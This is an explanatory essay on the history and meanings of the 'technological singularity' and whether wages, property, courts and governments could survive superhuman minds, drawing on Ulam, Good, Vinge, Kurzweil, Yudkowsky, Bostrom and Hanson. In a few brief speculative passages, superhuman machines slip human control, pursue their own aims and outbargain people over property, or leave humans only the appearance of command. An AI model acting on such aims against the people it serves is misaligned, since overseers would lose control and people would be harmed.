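# Whether a technological singularity would leave human institutions in place

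## What "singularity" has meant and what it is for an institution to survive

The technological singularity is a hypothesised transition that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about, in machines or in altered people. Writers agree on little beyond that. Some count a transition as a singularity only if ordinary people could not understand the world that followed. On their view, a future that still had wages, landlords, companies and parliaments would not qualify, however rich it was. Others define a singularity by its cause and leave open what becomes of society. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also raises the question of whether the ways people now earn a living, own things and govern themselves could outlast the arrival of minds better than their own.

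### History of the term

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, wrote the memoir, and the American Mathematical Society published it in 1958. In the draft, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

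The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation between friends, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people's interests might change and that curiosity about science might die out. The passage does not mention machine intelligence. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither approaches a finite value nor goes to infinity. However close to the point one stays, the function comes as near as one likes to every complex number. Ulam did not indicate how far he meant the mathematical comparison to go. He claimed that human affairs could not go on in their present form, which is different from claiming that nobody could understand what replaced them.

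The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. That machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This condition means that Good could picture humans still in charge afterwards.

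Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected Good's mechanism to the word "singularity", first in a 1983 essay for *Omni* magazine and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He held that people could not foresee what minds greater than their own would do. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained the name by pointing to its use in mathematics, where a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite there.

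In one version of the idea, computer speed grows without limit in a finite time. Suppose speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that from some date the designers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4, speed would pass every finite bound within four years if there were no physical limits, though there presumably are. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. Under ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every two calendar years, speed would be finite on every date.

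That makes the best-known use of the word slightly odd. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the term, built his case on exponential curves. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, he described a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". The concepts that give people's lives meaning would change too, "from our business models to the cycle of human life". So one of the standard definitions does mention an economic institution, but Kurzweil expected it to be transformed, and a transformed business model presumably still belongs to a business. Although he described the singularity by its effect on human life, he dated it by its cause, choosing 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to far exceed the sum of human brainpower by then.

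### Attempts to separate the meanings

By the 2000s people were using the word for all of these things at once. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on artificial intelligence, complained that the ideas were being mixed into a "Singularity paste" and sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder version of it.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
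| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive. |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far. Once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind. | Knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
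| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence is the source of technology, and technology that improves intelligence closes the loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Superintelligence here means a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The "more than one" in the last row comes from nuclear physics, where it is the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. If each improvement led on average to 0.9 further ones, a single improvement would yield an average of ten in all, counting itself, before the process died out. At 1.1, the expected number of new improvements would grow with every round until something outside the process stopped it.

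Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. That forecast contradicts the Event Horizon school, which rules out forecasts of anything a superhuman mind has a hand in. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion school, because progress would by then run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old curve. Those two schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Anyone who holds that an explosion will run all the way to superintelligence is already predicting a good deal about the period that the Event Horizon school considers unpredictable.

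The strong claims differ in what they let us conclude about institutions. Someone who trusts the curves can try to forecast employment, but if the strong Event Horizon claim is right, nobody can predict whether jobs will disappear or stay. The Intelligence Explosion claim is about the growth of machine ability, and by itself it implies nothing about courts or wages.

Yudkowsky also complained that many definitions of the singularity come with no argument. His example was an old FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, which defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition. The same doubt applies to defining the singularity as a change that no human institution outlives. Institutions then fail to survive a singularity by definition, but the definition provides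 no evidence about whether such a change will ever come.

An earlier exchange had already put the problem more exactly. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, records, thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians' mailing list. One of the thirteen was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found at least three distinct things under the one name:

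- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** someone creates minds greater than human ones.
- **Unpredictability:** there is a point beyond which people know next to nothing about the future and, further, cannot come to know it.

Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology (machines that build objects molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he did not think it would amount to a singularity, because human designers would still struggle with enormously complex products. He thought a singularity might still occur with superintelligence and no nanotechnology.

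Bostrom then asked what people should say if Verticality and Superintelligence turned out to be true but Unpredictability did not. They could say that there was no singularity, or that there was one and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past each other. He thought including Unpredictability in the definition was unfortunate because it discourages people from thinking about what comes after the singularity.

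In his replies Vinge treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence and agreed that nanotechnology alone would not be enough. He reduced his idea to two points: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point only makes a comparison with the past, so it is much weaker than Unpredictability, although he admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version. In a follow-up message in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) added that, given these two points, the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted". This is an important concession, since Vinge gave the word its modern use and his two points do not rule out a post-human world with prices and governments.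 He also wrote that lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to workers moving between sectors, would be a symptom that the singularity was on its way.

Some later writers have been wary of the word. In a survey of the case for an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser (2012) first listed popular claims and declined to defend them. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under the term. According to the glossary of LessWrong, a discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, the word has several meanings, but the site mostly uses it to mean an intelligence explosion.

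### Cause-side and effect-side definitions

Most of these proposals define the singularity by either its cause or its effects. A cause-side definition identifies it by what sets off the change, such as superhuman intelligence or runaway self-improvement. Good's explosion and Bostrom's Superintelligence are examples. An effect-side definition identifies it by what the change does to human understanding and society, as Ulam's remark and Kurzweil's description do. Many definitions mix the two. Transpolitica, for instance, requires a radical break in history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans as the trigger, a transition of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Bostrom's question applies directly to a definition like that. An event that met the first three conditions would not count as a singularity if somebody had foreseen the outcome.

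One can apply a cause-side definition by examining the machines, but an effect-side definition also requires examining people, and the answer depends on which people. When a correspondent on a mailing list defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, replied that this made it relative to the observer and the moment. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even amid an explosion of computing power. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"*, agreed in part, saying that someone who became greater than human along the way would see a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it.

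The strictest effect-side view, which may be called the incomprehensibility criterion, addresses the difficulty by specifying the observer. It counts a transition as a singularity only if unaugmented humans (people whose minds have not been technically enhanced) could not understand what follows it.

Even with the observer fixed, effects on society can occur without effects on understanding, and vice versa. People might understand perfectly well a world in which nobody had a job. They might also keep shopping every week in a market whose prices were set by dealings between machines that no human could follow. So anyone who argues that surviving markets would prove there had been no singularity must also assume that people can understand a society if they still recognise its institutions, which is not obviously true.

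### What it means for an institution to survive

An institution here means a lasting set of rules that organises social life, such as property, wage labour, the firm, the court or the state. A particular company can go bankrupt while the firm as an institution survives.

Two other terms describe conditions that might strain institutions. Post-scarcity means that most goods cost so little that people need not work or compete for them. It threatens institutions that exist to distribute scarce goods, although some goods, such as a house on a particular beach, could remain scarce. A posthuman is a being, either an altered human or an artificial one, whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Existing rules about ownership, employment and voting developed among people with roughly similar abilities and a single lifespan each, and they might not suit posthumans.

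It can be hard to say whether an institution has survived, even without a singularity. The British monarch still opens Parliament, reads out a speech on the government's plans, and gives assent to bills before they become law. But ministers write the speech, and no monarch has refused assent since 1708. The crown has survived in form, since its rules and offices remain, but mostly not in function, since it no longer does for people what it once did, which was to govern them. Function can also survive without form. France abolished its kings, and its presidents now command the armed forces and sign laws into effect.

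A job or a parliament could also keep its form after losing its function. A person might keep a contract, a title and a monthly salary at a firm that had no use for their work, and voters might go on electing a legislature that approved whatever its machines drafted. Whether we thought much had changed could depend on whether we looked at the offices and ceremonies or at what the salary was for and who had decided on the laws.

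Whether the word "singularity" would still apply if markets, jobs and governments remained depends on the definition. Suppose machines far more capable than any person arrived quickly, and people still went to work, paid rent and voted. This would be a singularity by Good's definition. By Kurzweil's, the answer depends on how deeply life had changed while institutions kept their familiar names. By the incomprehensibility criterion, it depends on whether people could still make sense of what was happening around them.

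## The argument that a singularity must be beyond human comprehension

Vinge's 1993 paper influenced the incomprehensibility criterion more than any other text did. The paper is short and informal and relies heavily on analogies. Most of it is about minds and the speed of technical progress, with little about wages, courts or elections. Concluding that such institutions would disappear requires premises that are not in the paper.

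### Vinge's argument in 1993

Vinge compared how animals, humans and machines solve problems. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, in which a variation is tested by whether the creatures that carry it leave offspring. In Vinge's phrase, "the world acts as its own simulator". Humans can run the test in their heads. Someone about to cross a river on a log can picture it rolling over and look for a bridge, while natural selection might produce the same caution only after many animals had drowned. Vinge thought this ability let people solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people in the same way, and that the new era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. From the human point of view, he concluded,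 all the previous rules would go, and people would have to discard their models of the world.

The comparison supports a claim about speed better than one about comprehension. If machines did in a year what human scientists would have done in a thousand, people would fall hopelessly behind, but a patient person might still be able to learn any one discovery.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would produce better guesses about the world after the singularity. But he admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe precisely. The case for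 incomprehensibility therefore depends on a kind of mind that its main advocate struggled to describe. That is perhaps what one should expect if he was right, but it makes the case difficult to check.

Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers like himself had been the first to feel the problem. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had once been able to set the strangest possibilities millions of years in the future. When they extrapolated more carefully, they met "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. Even an empire of a few planets now seemed to belong to posthumans, as galactic empires once had. Presumably this is because a novelist has to invent the characters' plans, and cannot do so for characters much cleverer than the novelist.

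Novelists' inability to imagine life after a singularity is weak evidence about society, because a novel needs far more detail than most questions about society do. Damien Sullivan made a similar point in the mailing-list debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He wrote that if a singularity is only a point past which science-fiction writers cannot imagine stories, then human beings could dissolve into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. Economists calculate national output mostly from market prices, so the world Sullivan describes would still have markets even though novelists could not imagine stories set in it.

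The paper is also clearer about wealth than its reputation suggests. Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity and said that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. He was referring to the biologist Gunther Stent's prediction of a golden age that would also be the end of progress. On this account, great wealth without superhuman minds is not a singularity, whatever institutions go with it. Vinge did not say how to classify a future that has both great wealth and superhuman minds but keeps existing institutions, such as landlords.

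### Minds that can be copied, merged and resized

Near the end of the paper, Vinge described what strong superhumanity might involve. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which carry little information per second. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at many different rates, some vastly higher. If two minds could share everything they know and feel from moment to moment, it would be unclear why they should count as two. Vinge asked what would happen when parts of a self could be copied and merged, and when a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He called these essential features of the singularity and thought they would make the era strange no matter how kindly it was brought about.

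Immortality raises a similar problem. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop. To live indefinitely it would have to keep growing, and Vinge wondered what fellow feeling it could then have for the person it had once been.

Vinge came nearest to a conclusion about institutions when he discussed morality. He wrote that the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with narrow links between them. His argument is that a human practice that depends on certain facts about minds no longer fits once those facts change. He still expected other ethical notions to apply, and he suggested rules that would separate self from others according to how much information passed between them. He also mentioned a rule he remembered from I. J. Good, that one should treat one's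 inferiors as one would wish to be treated by one's superiors. By the same reasoning, other institutions with related functions might replace property or contract.

### From minds to institutions

Someone who holds that surviving institutions rule out a singularity could extend Vinge's argument like this:

1. Contracts, wages, votes and punishment work only among persons who are separate, countable, mortal and of roughly equal ability.
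2. Once strongly superhuman minds exist, they will do most of what matters in the economy and in government, and they will not be persons of that sort.
3. When the facts that an institution relies on no longer hold, the institution does not carry over.
4. Therefore a world with strongly superhuman minds will not have contracts, wages, votes or punishment.
5. A transition is a singularity only if it produces strongly superhuman minds.
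6. Therefore a future that still has these institutions has not passed through a singularity.

It is easy to see why someone might accept the first premise. An election gives each person one vote, which would be hard to enforce if a voter could make a thousand copies the night before and merge with them the day after. A contract binds whoever signed it, but the two parties might have merged by the time a debt falls due, leaving no separate debtor and creditor. A ten-year prison sentence is a serious punishment because people have only a few decades of adult life, but it might mean little to a mind that expects to live for a million years or has another copy at liberty. If a company could split off part of a mind for an afternoon's work and merge it back by evening, it is unclear who should receive the wage. Agreements also depend on the parties having roughly equal understanding. Courts already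 refuse to enforce many agreements with children, and an ordinary adult might understand a superhuman's offer about as well as a child understands a mortgage.

Of the four premises that do not follow from others, only (5) is purely a definition, and it is close to Vinge's own. Premise (2) is a prediction. Premise (1) is a claim about how present institutions work, and one can test it before superhuman minds exist. Premise (3) is partly a prediction and partly a decision about words. For example, if people replaced "one person, one vote" with votes in proportion to the computing power a mind used, some would say that elections had ended and others that the rules of elections had changed.

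Under the definition in (5), the conclusion could turn out to be false. Superhuman minds might arrive and wages might still exist, in which case one of the first three premises would be wrong. An advocate could avoid this risk by including the loss of institutions in the definition, but then the premises about minds would be unnecessary.

The first premise looks too strong for contracts, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Vinge. He attached to his 1998 replies an essay, written two years earlier, that looked for existing models of how posthuman minds might live together. One model was bacteria, which trade genes across what biologists would otherwise call species, so that even the losers in a competition pass on useful solutions. The other was the business corporation. Vinge observed that corporations have only low barriers between one self and another and constantly change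 in size. Corporations routinely sign contracts even though they merge, split and can outlive their founders, which is roughly what supposedly makes superhuman minds unfit for contracts.

A defender of the premise could reply that a corporation depends on people for its stability. Directors sign for it, shareholders own it, and a merger takes months of paperwork during which everyone knows who owes what. Minds that merged and split by the second might overwhelm any such arrangement. That reply seems fair, but it shifts the argument from what these minds are to how fast they change. Some institutions would also be in more danger than others. Parties that are not human can already make contracts and own property, but corporations mostly cannot vote in elections for public office and cannot go to prison, so voting and imprisonment look much more dependent on human bodies and lifespans.

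The prediction in (2) also has a gap, because Vinge's remarks on copying and merging are about strongly superhuman minds. Weakly superhuman minds, such as scanned human brains running on fast computers, might stay as separate as people are now, and in 1998 he agreed that in the most conservative case such people would not become much greater within themselves. Even if strongly superhuman minds did take over the important work, ordinary humans could keep hiring, suing and electing one another. The argument reaches (4) only by assuming that those arrangements would also collapse or would be too marginal to count.

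### Yudkowsky's statement of 1998

Yudkowsky gave the boldest early version of the claim about institutions in his comment for Hanson's discussion of Vinge. He wrote that humans might survive the singularity, "but human civilization won't", and he expected human society to disappear along with human bodies and the familiar physical world.

Yudkowsky's reasoning extended beyond the premises about persons. He argued that people imagine the future by keeping their ordinary assumptions and adding one change. Someone who asks what jobs will pay after the singularity, for example, assumes that there will be jobs. He wanted people to trace each assumption to its causes and see whether those would still operate. His test for an argument was whether it could be programmed into an AI that started with no assumptions. He traced human norms to evolution, the physics of large objects, and game theory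 (the study of how agents with different aims deal with one another) as it applies to mortals. He claimed that none of the three would survive.

The test is a good one, but the argument is least finished in its claim about game theory, which matters most for institutions. Property and courts exist because many agents want different things and there is not enough for all of them. Yudkowsky asked, but did not answer, whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals, whether resources would be limited, and whether there would be more than one agent. If the answer to any of these questions is no, courts would have little to do. If all three answers are yes, superintelligences would need some way to settle who gets what, and his comment does not rule out that they would use ownership.

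In the later debate on the mailing list, he took another approach and asked sceptics whether they accepted that the world a million or a billion years from now would be unknowable to people today. Anyone who did, he said, already agreed that a singularity was possible and was only disputing how soon it would come. The point is partly fair, but it makes the speed of the change the reason people can't follow it. If the same change took a million years, each generation might understand the world it lived in, and few people would describe the slow disappearance of parliaments over that time as beyond human comprehension.

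Yudkowsky has since withdrawn part of this. In the 1998 comment he also argued that the singularity would be good, because superintelligences would work out what was truly good and act on it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he wrote that his 1997 self had been wrong about morality, and that it was an error to try to argue that a superintelligence would be moral. The forecast about civilisation does not depend on that argument, since a superintelligence could dismantle a society with good or bad motives. But he has also disowned his early work in general, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as written by a different person who happens to share his name, so it would be a mistake to cite the 1998 sentence as his present view. Even at the time he warned that one of his best-known illustrations, in which computing power goes to infinity because computers design faster computers,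 did not describe a plausible situation.

### Vinge's restatement and Hanson's complaint

Vinge was meanwhile moving towards more modest claims. The critics had mostly objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, which he had illustrated by comparing people to goldfish. He still thought it very credible that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", a milder claim. He also said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to see more merit in a "more level-headed view" of superhumanity.

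On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than that of a human mind. People are unaware of most of what their brains do, and a superhuman could likewise do a vast amount of unconscious work while a fairly ordinary conscious part made the decisions. It would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It is easy to picture such a creature owning a house or holding a job, even though nobody could explain how it came by its ideas.

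Although Vinge had granted that people who became superhuman along the way would see only a horizon, he still thought the change would be a break and preferred the word "singularity". He saw one advantage in "horizon", that it implied continuing change, but he thought it made the future sound like earlier technical changes, to which flexible human minds could adapt, and suggested that the same people would be there throughout. He compared the change to an embryo of four cells becoming a child. The child could be described as the embryo with improvements, and in some sense it does contain the embryo, but the change is so large that it would be odd to say the embryo had moved towards a horizon.

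The analogy of an embryo growing into a child is useful for thinking about institutions because it shows that something can change continuously without surviving as the same kind of thing. A stock exchange could turn by small steps into a system that machines use to divide up energy. Even if it never closed for a day, it would no longer be a stock exchange, just as a child is no longer an embryo. The analogy gives less support to the claim that a singularity must be beyond human comprehension, because an embryo understands nothing to begin with and its growth therefore cannot show how understanding is lost.

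Hanson had set up the discussion to pin down one definite idea, and at first he was encouraged. On 7 September 1998 he wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the refined wording. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was correct but worried that it was too abstract to debate until somebody turned it into a specific model. Then, on 16 September, Vinge explained that his two points left the form of the post-human world unspecified. Hanson conceded, replying "O.K. Uncle". He now thought Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson added that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but that those opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them.

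Hanson's criticism is slightly harsh. "Less understandable in kind" is a more specific claim than "big", since a very large change can be easy to understand. Vinge had also ranked his scenarios by likelihood, and he put a very fast takeoff in networks of many small processes first. But Hanson was right that the concept itself no longer gave any indication of what the later world would contain.

### Whether the weaker version still excludes familiar institutions

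The restated claim is only about progress, so it implies little about wages or parliaments. If machines designed effective medicines by methods that no chemist could follow, that would arguably be a less understandable kind of progress. But hospitals could still buy the medicines and pay nurses to give them to patients, and voters could still argue about the cost.

Vinge's own scenarios also support this. In one, "Metaman", which comes from a book by Gregory Stock, people and their machines gradually join into something like a single worldwide organism. Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff in that case, and he ranked it level with the enhancement of human intelligence. Trade and large organisations would do much to hold such an organism together. He also described a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth while fierce competition goes on elsewhere.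 Those humans could presumably keep institutions such as town councils.

So the weaker version excludes familiar institutions only if someone adds back the premises about persons, which need their own evidence. It does threaten institutions' ability to do their work where that work requires people to understand what is new. A landlord can collect rent without knowing how the building works, but a patent examiner has to judge whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, and a safety regulator has to judge whether a reactor design is sound. If no human could follow the designs, the examiner and the regulator might keep their offices and sign whatever the machines recommended. Vinge imagined something like this on a larger scale in 1993. Among the kinder outcomes for people who chose to remain unaltered, he suggested giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike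 slaves".

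## What it would take for a society to be incomprehensible

A patent examiner who approves a machine that no human could have designed may still know what it does, who wants it and what it costs. He has lost one kind of understanding and kept others. A society of superhuman minds might also defeat human understanding in some ways but not in others. At least five possibilities are worth keeping apart:

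- People cannot predict the details, meaning the particular steps that the society will take.
- People cannot predict the outcomes, even roughly.
- People cannot follow what happened even afterwards, however patiently someone explains it.
- People cannot imagine what life is like for those who live there.
- No single person can grasp how the society works, though a group can do so between them.

Vinge's early claim that the future lay behind an opaque wall did not distinguish between these senses of incomprehensibility. His milder 1998 claim, that progress would become less understandable, seems mostly about explanation.

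### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The boldest argument for unpredictability is the Event Horizon school's strong claim that only an equal mind can foresee what a mind will do. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. The argument is sound for exact moves, because anyone who could always predict the computer's next move could play those moves themselves and be just as strong.

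It does not follow that nobody can predict the result. Chess players have ratings on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised, and a formula turns the gap between two ratings into a forecast. If the stronger player's rating is higher by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With no gap the expected score is 0.5. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games at 800 points, the weaker player could expect about one point, perhaps from two draws. As the gap grows, an ordinary spectator becomes more certain of the result without getting any better at guessing the moves.

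Yudkowsky made the same point in later essays. Someone who knows little chess would guess the same moves for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, but can still expect Kasparov to win. He eventually called this "Vingean uncertainty". As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its particular actions and more sure that it will get what it wants.

The forecast depends on more than a gap in ability. The spectator has to know that both players want to win, since a champion teaching a child might lose on purpose. Ratings are also based on past games, and there is no such record for superhuman societies. Most importantly for institutions, the formula applies only if the players keep playing chess. Whether courts or wages will survive depends on whether the rules of the game will last, which cannot be predicted from ratings. The chess example therefore shows only that outcomes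 can be predictable when details are not. It may even support a gloomy forecast, because if superhuman machines had aims of their own and bargained with people over property, people would probably do badly, by means they had not foreseen.

### How much counts as a prediction

A creature may need to know very little to live among more intelligent ones. In a mailing-list debate with colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney examined the popular analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. He reasoned that insects probably understand nothing in the human sense, but they do have a built-in model of the world that guides their behavior. A butterfly's model of people works to the extent that it avoids large animals, including people trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around humans, often in ways that harm people. Finney concluded that people might predict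 some simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

This is a good reply to the claim of total unpredictability, but it offers limited comfort. Those insects adapted to living with humans over many generations, and a great many died of their mistakes. People meeting the first superhuman minds would have no such preparation. A cockroach's model of people also fails once someone tries to kill it, because poisoned bait smells like food. Even a creature that can survive among minds it does not understand may be unable to take part in their institutions, just as a flea can live well in a parliament building without knowing anything about legislation.

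Commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, the physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he thought people make a prediction whenever they give different probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a high probability that he would. Nielsen used the name "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" for the claim that people can make no predictions beyond the arrival of an AI that dominates everything humans care about dominating, and he considered this claim far too pessimistic.

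Nielsen's main evidence was that scientists can find limits on future machines without knowing how those machines will work. Special relativity gives strong reasons to think that no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Nielsen also mentioned a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which computer scientists have proved that no computer, even a quantum one, can solve efficiently. A superhuman machine would run out of time or memory on fairly modest cases of it.

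Some of these limits apply to institutions. If nothing travels faster than light, a government on Earth would wait at least twenty years for an answer from a colony ten light years away, so the colony would have to manage its own daily affairs. But Nielsen was not sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is difficult to forecast even in the present society.

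Limits on computation also restrict machines less than they seem to. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) sets out an argument that finding mathematical proofs is provably hard, but notes that the argument concerns a problem with infinitely many instances. Such a result guarantees only that some instances are hard, so a machine might still solve every instance that anyone cared about.

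Nielsen's test is also very easy to pass. Someone who gives money a 51 per cent chance of surviving has made a prediction by Nielsen's standard, though hardly a useful one. Equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possible futures. Money's survival gets a probability of a half if the only alternative is that it disappears, but a quarter if one splits disappearance into rationing, gift-giving and allocation by machines.

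Bostrom objected on practical grounds to the idea of total unpredictability. If people can know nothing about the world after a singularity, they cannot anticipate how their present actions will affect it, and they have no reason to try to steer the transition in a desirable direction. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, had complained that people use unpredictability to end a discussion, much as religious believers appeal to the will of God.

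A discouraging claim may still be true, and Bostrom's objection does not prove that anyone can predict what society would be like after a singularity. But someone who believed such predictions were impossible would have no grounds for preferring a superintelligence whose makers had tried to give it kind motives to one whose makers had not. They also could not claim to know that wages and parliaments will disappear.

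### Whether someone could explain it to us

The criterion looks stronger as a claim about explanation. Vinge's best-known illustration was that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this puts all minds on a single scale and assumes that no creature can understand one far above it. In his view, goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, from more restricted ones, and human language is general. Even a very stupid computer can take in almost anything if a programmer explains it in enough detail. Hanson accepted that the best account of some new minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not learn them.

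Damien Sullivan, replying to an earlier argument by Yudkowsky, reached a similar view through the theory of computation. He thought that many people could act as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given the right program and unlimited memory and time. Superhuman minds might be faster and hold more at once, but he compared this to the difference between a computer with 16 megabytes of memory and one with 4 kilobytes. He saw no evidence that such minds would differ from human ones in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

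The best answer to both is that people have limited memory and time. Suppose a machine performs 10^15 operations in a second. A person working through them by hand, at one per second, would need about 32 million years. Even then, they might not know what the calculation was about, since a person can follow instructions for moving symbols without knowing what the symbols mean. Sullivan conceded part of this, allowing that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that beings who thought a thousand times faster could produce what he called a "practical singularity".

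Hanson's condition of "enough detail" has the same weakness. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. A trillion-word explanation would take about 380 such lifetimes. Good teachers shorten explanations, and a new concept can sometimes replace a thousand pages of calculation, so a difficult subject may not always need a long explanation. But most long strings of random digits have no description much shorter than themselves, and some facts about a superhuman society might likewise have no short explanation.

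A society could contain many facts whose explanations are too long for people to take in and still be fairly easy to live in. A tenant who wants to know why the rent went up might learn that a machine had another use for the land. The tenant could understand that without understanding what the machine was doing. Renting would be in trouble only if the explanations it needs, such as who owes what to whom, were also too long to take in.

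### Imagination and divided understanding

Bostrom accepted the goldfish comparison in one respect. People might know that posthumans had arranged the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to imagine what that pleasure felt like. He did not think this would prevent unaugmented humans from usefully predicting much of what posthumans did. Zoologists, similarly, know a lot about how bats hunt by echo but presumably cannot imagine how it feels. Most trade does not require people to imagine one another's experiences. Criminal courts may be more affected, because jurors often judge a defendant's intent by imagining themselves in the defendant's place.

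People are already used to things that no individual understands. In the debate between Finney and colleagues, Sullivan remarked that supposedly no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. Its engineers understand it collectively, and Hanson likewise argued that groups manage systems too complex for any member. He also claimed that humanity has no limit on the complexity it can handle, which seems too strong. Engineers can divide up the work on an aircraft because the engine and the wing meet at a few well-defined points. If 380 people shared out the trillion-word explanation and every part depended on details in all the others, none of them could tell whether the whole was coherent.

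If a singularity only required a society too complex for one person to understand, it would have happened long ago. Sullivan was willing to accept this, and credited language, money, writing and law, which let people cooperate in large, flexible firms. On that view, institutions help make a society incomprehensible to its individual members, so their survival would hardly be evidence against a singularity.

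### Whose understanding counts

The result of any of these tests also depends on who takes it. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, thought that most people already could not predict how their society would develop. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon belongs to an observer, people can cross it at many different points, and it keeps moving. Michael Lorrey, a member of the mailing list, developed a similar idea in the exchange between Finney and colleagues. As technology amplifies people's intelligence, they can also imagine more, so the limit of what they can foresee keeps moving ahead of them and they never reach the singularity. Those who have fallen too far behind may already find the most advanced societies incomprehensible.

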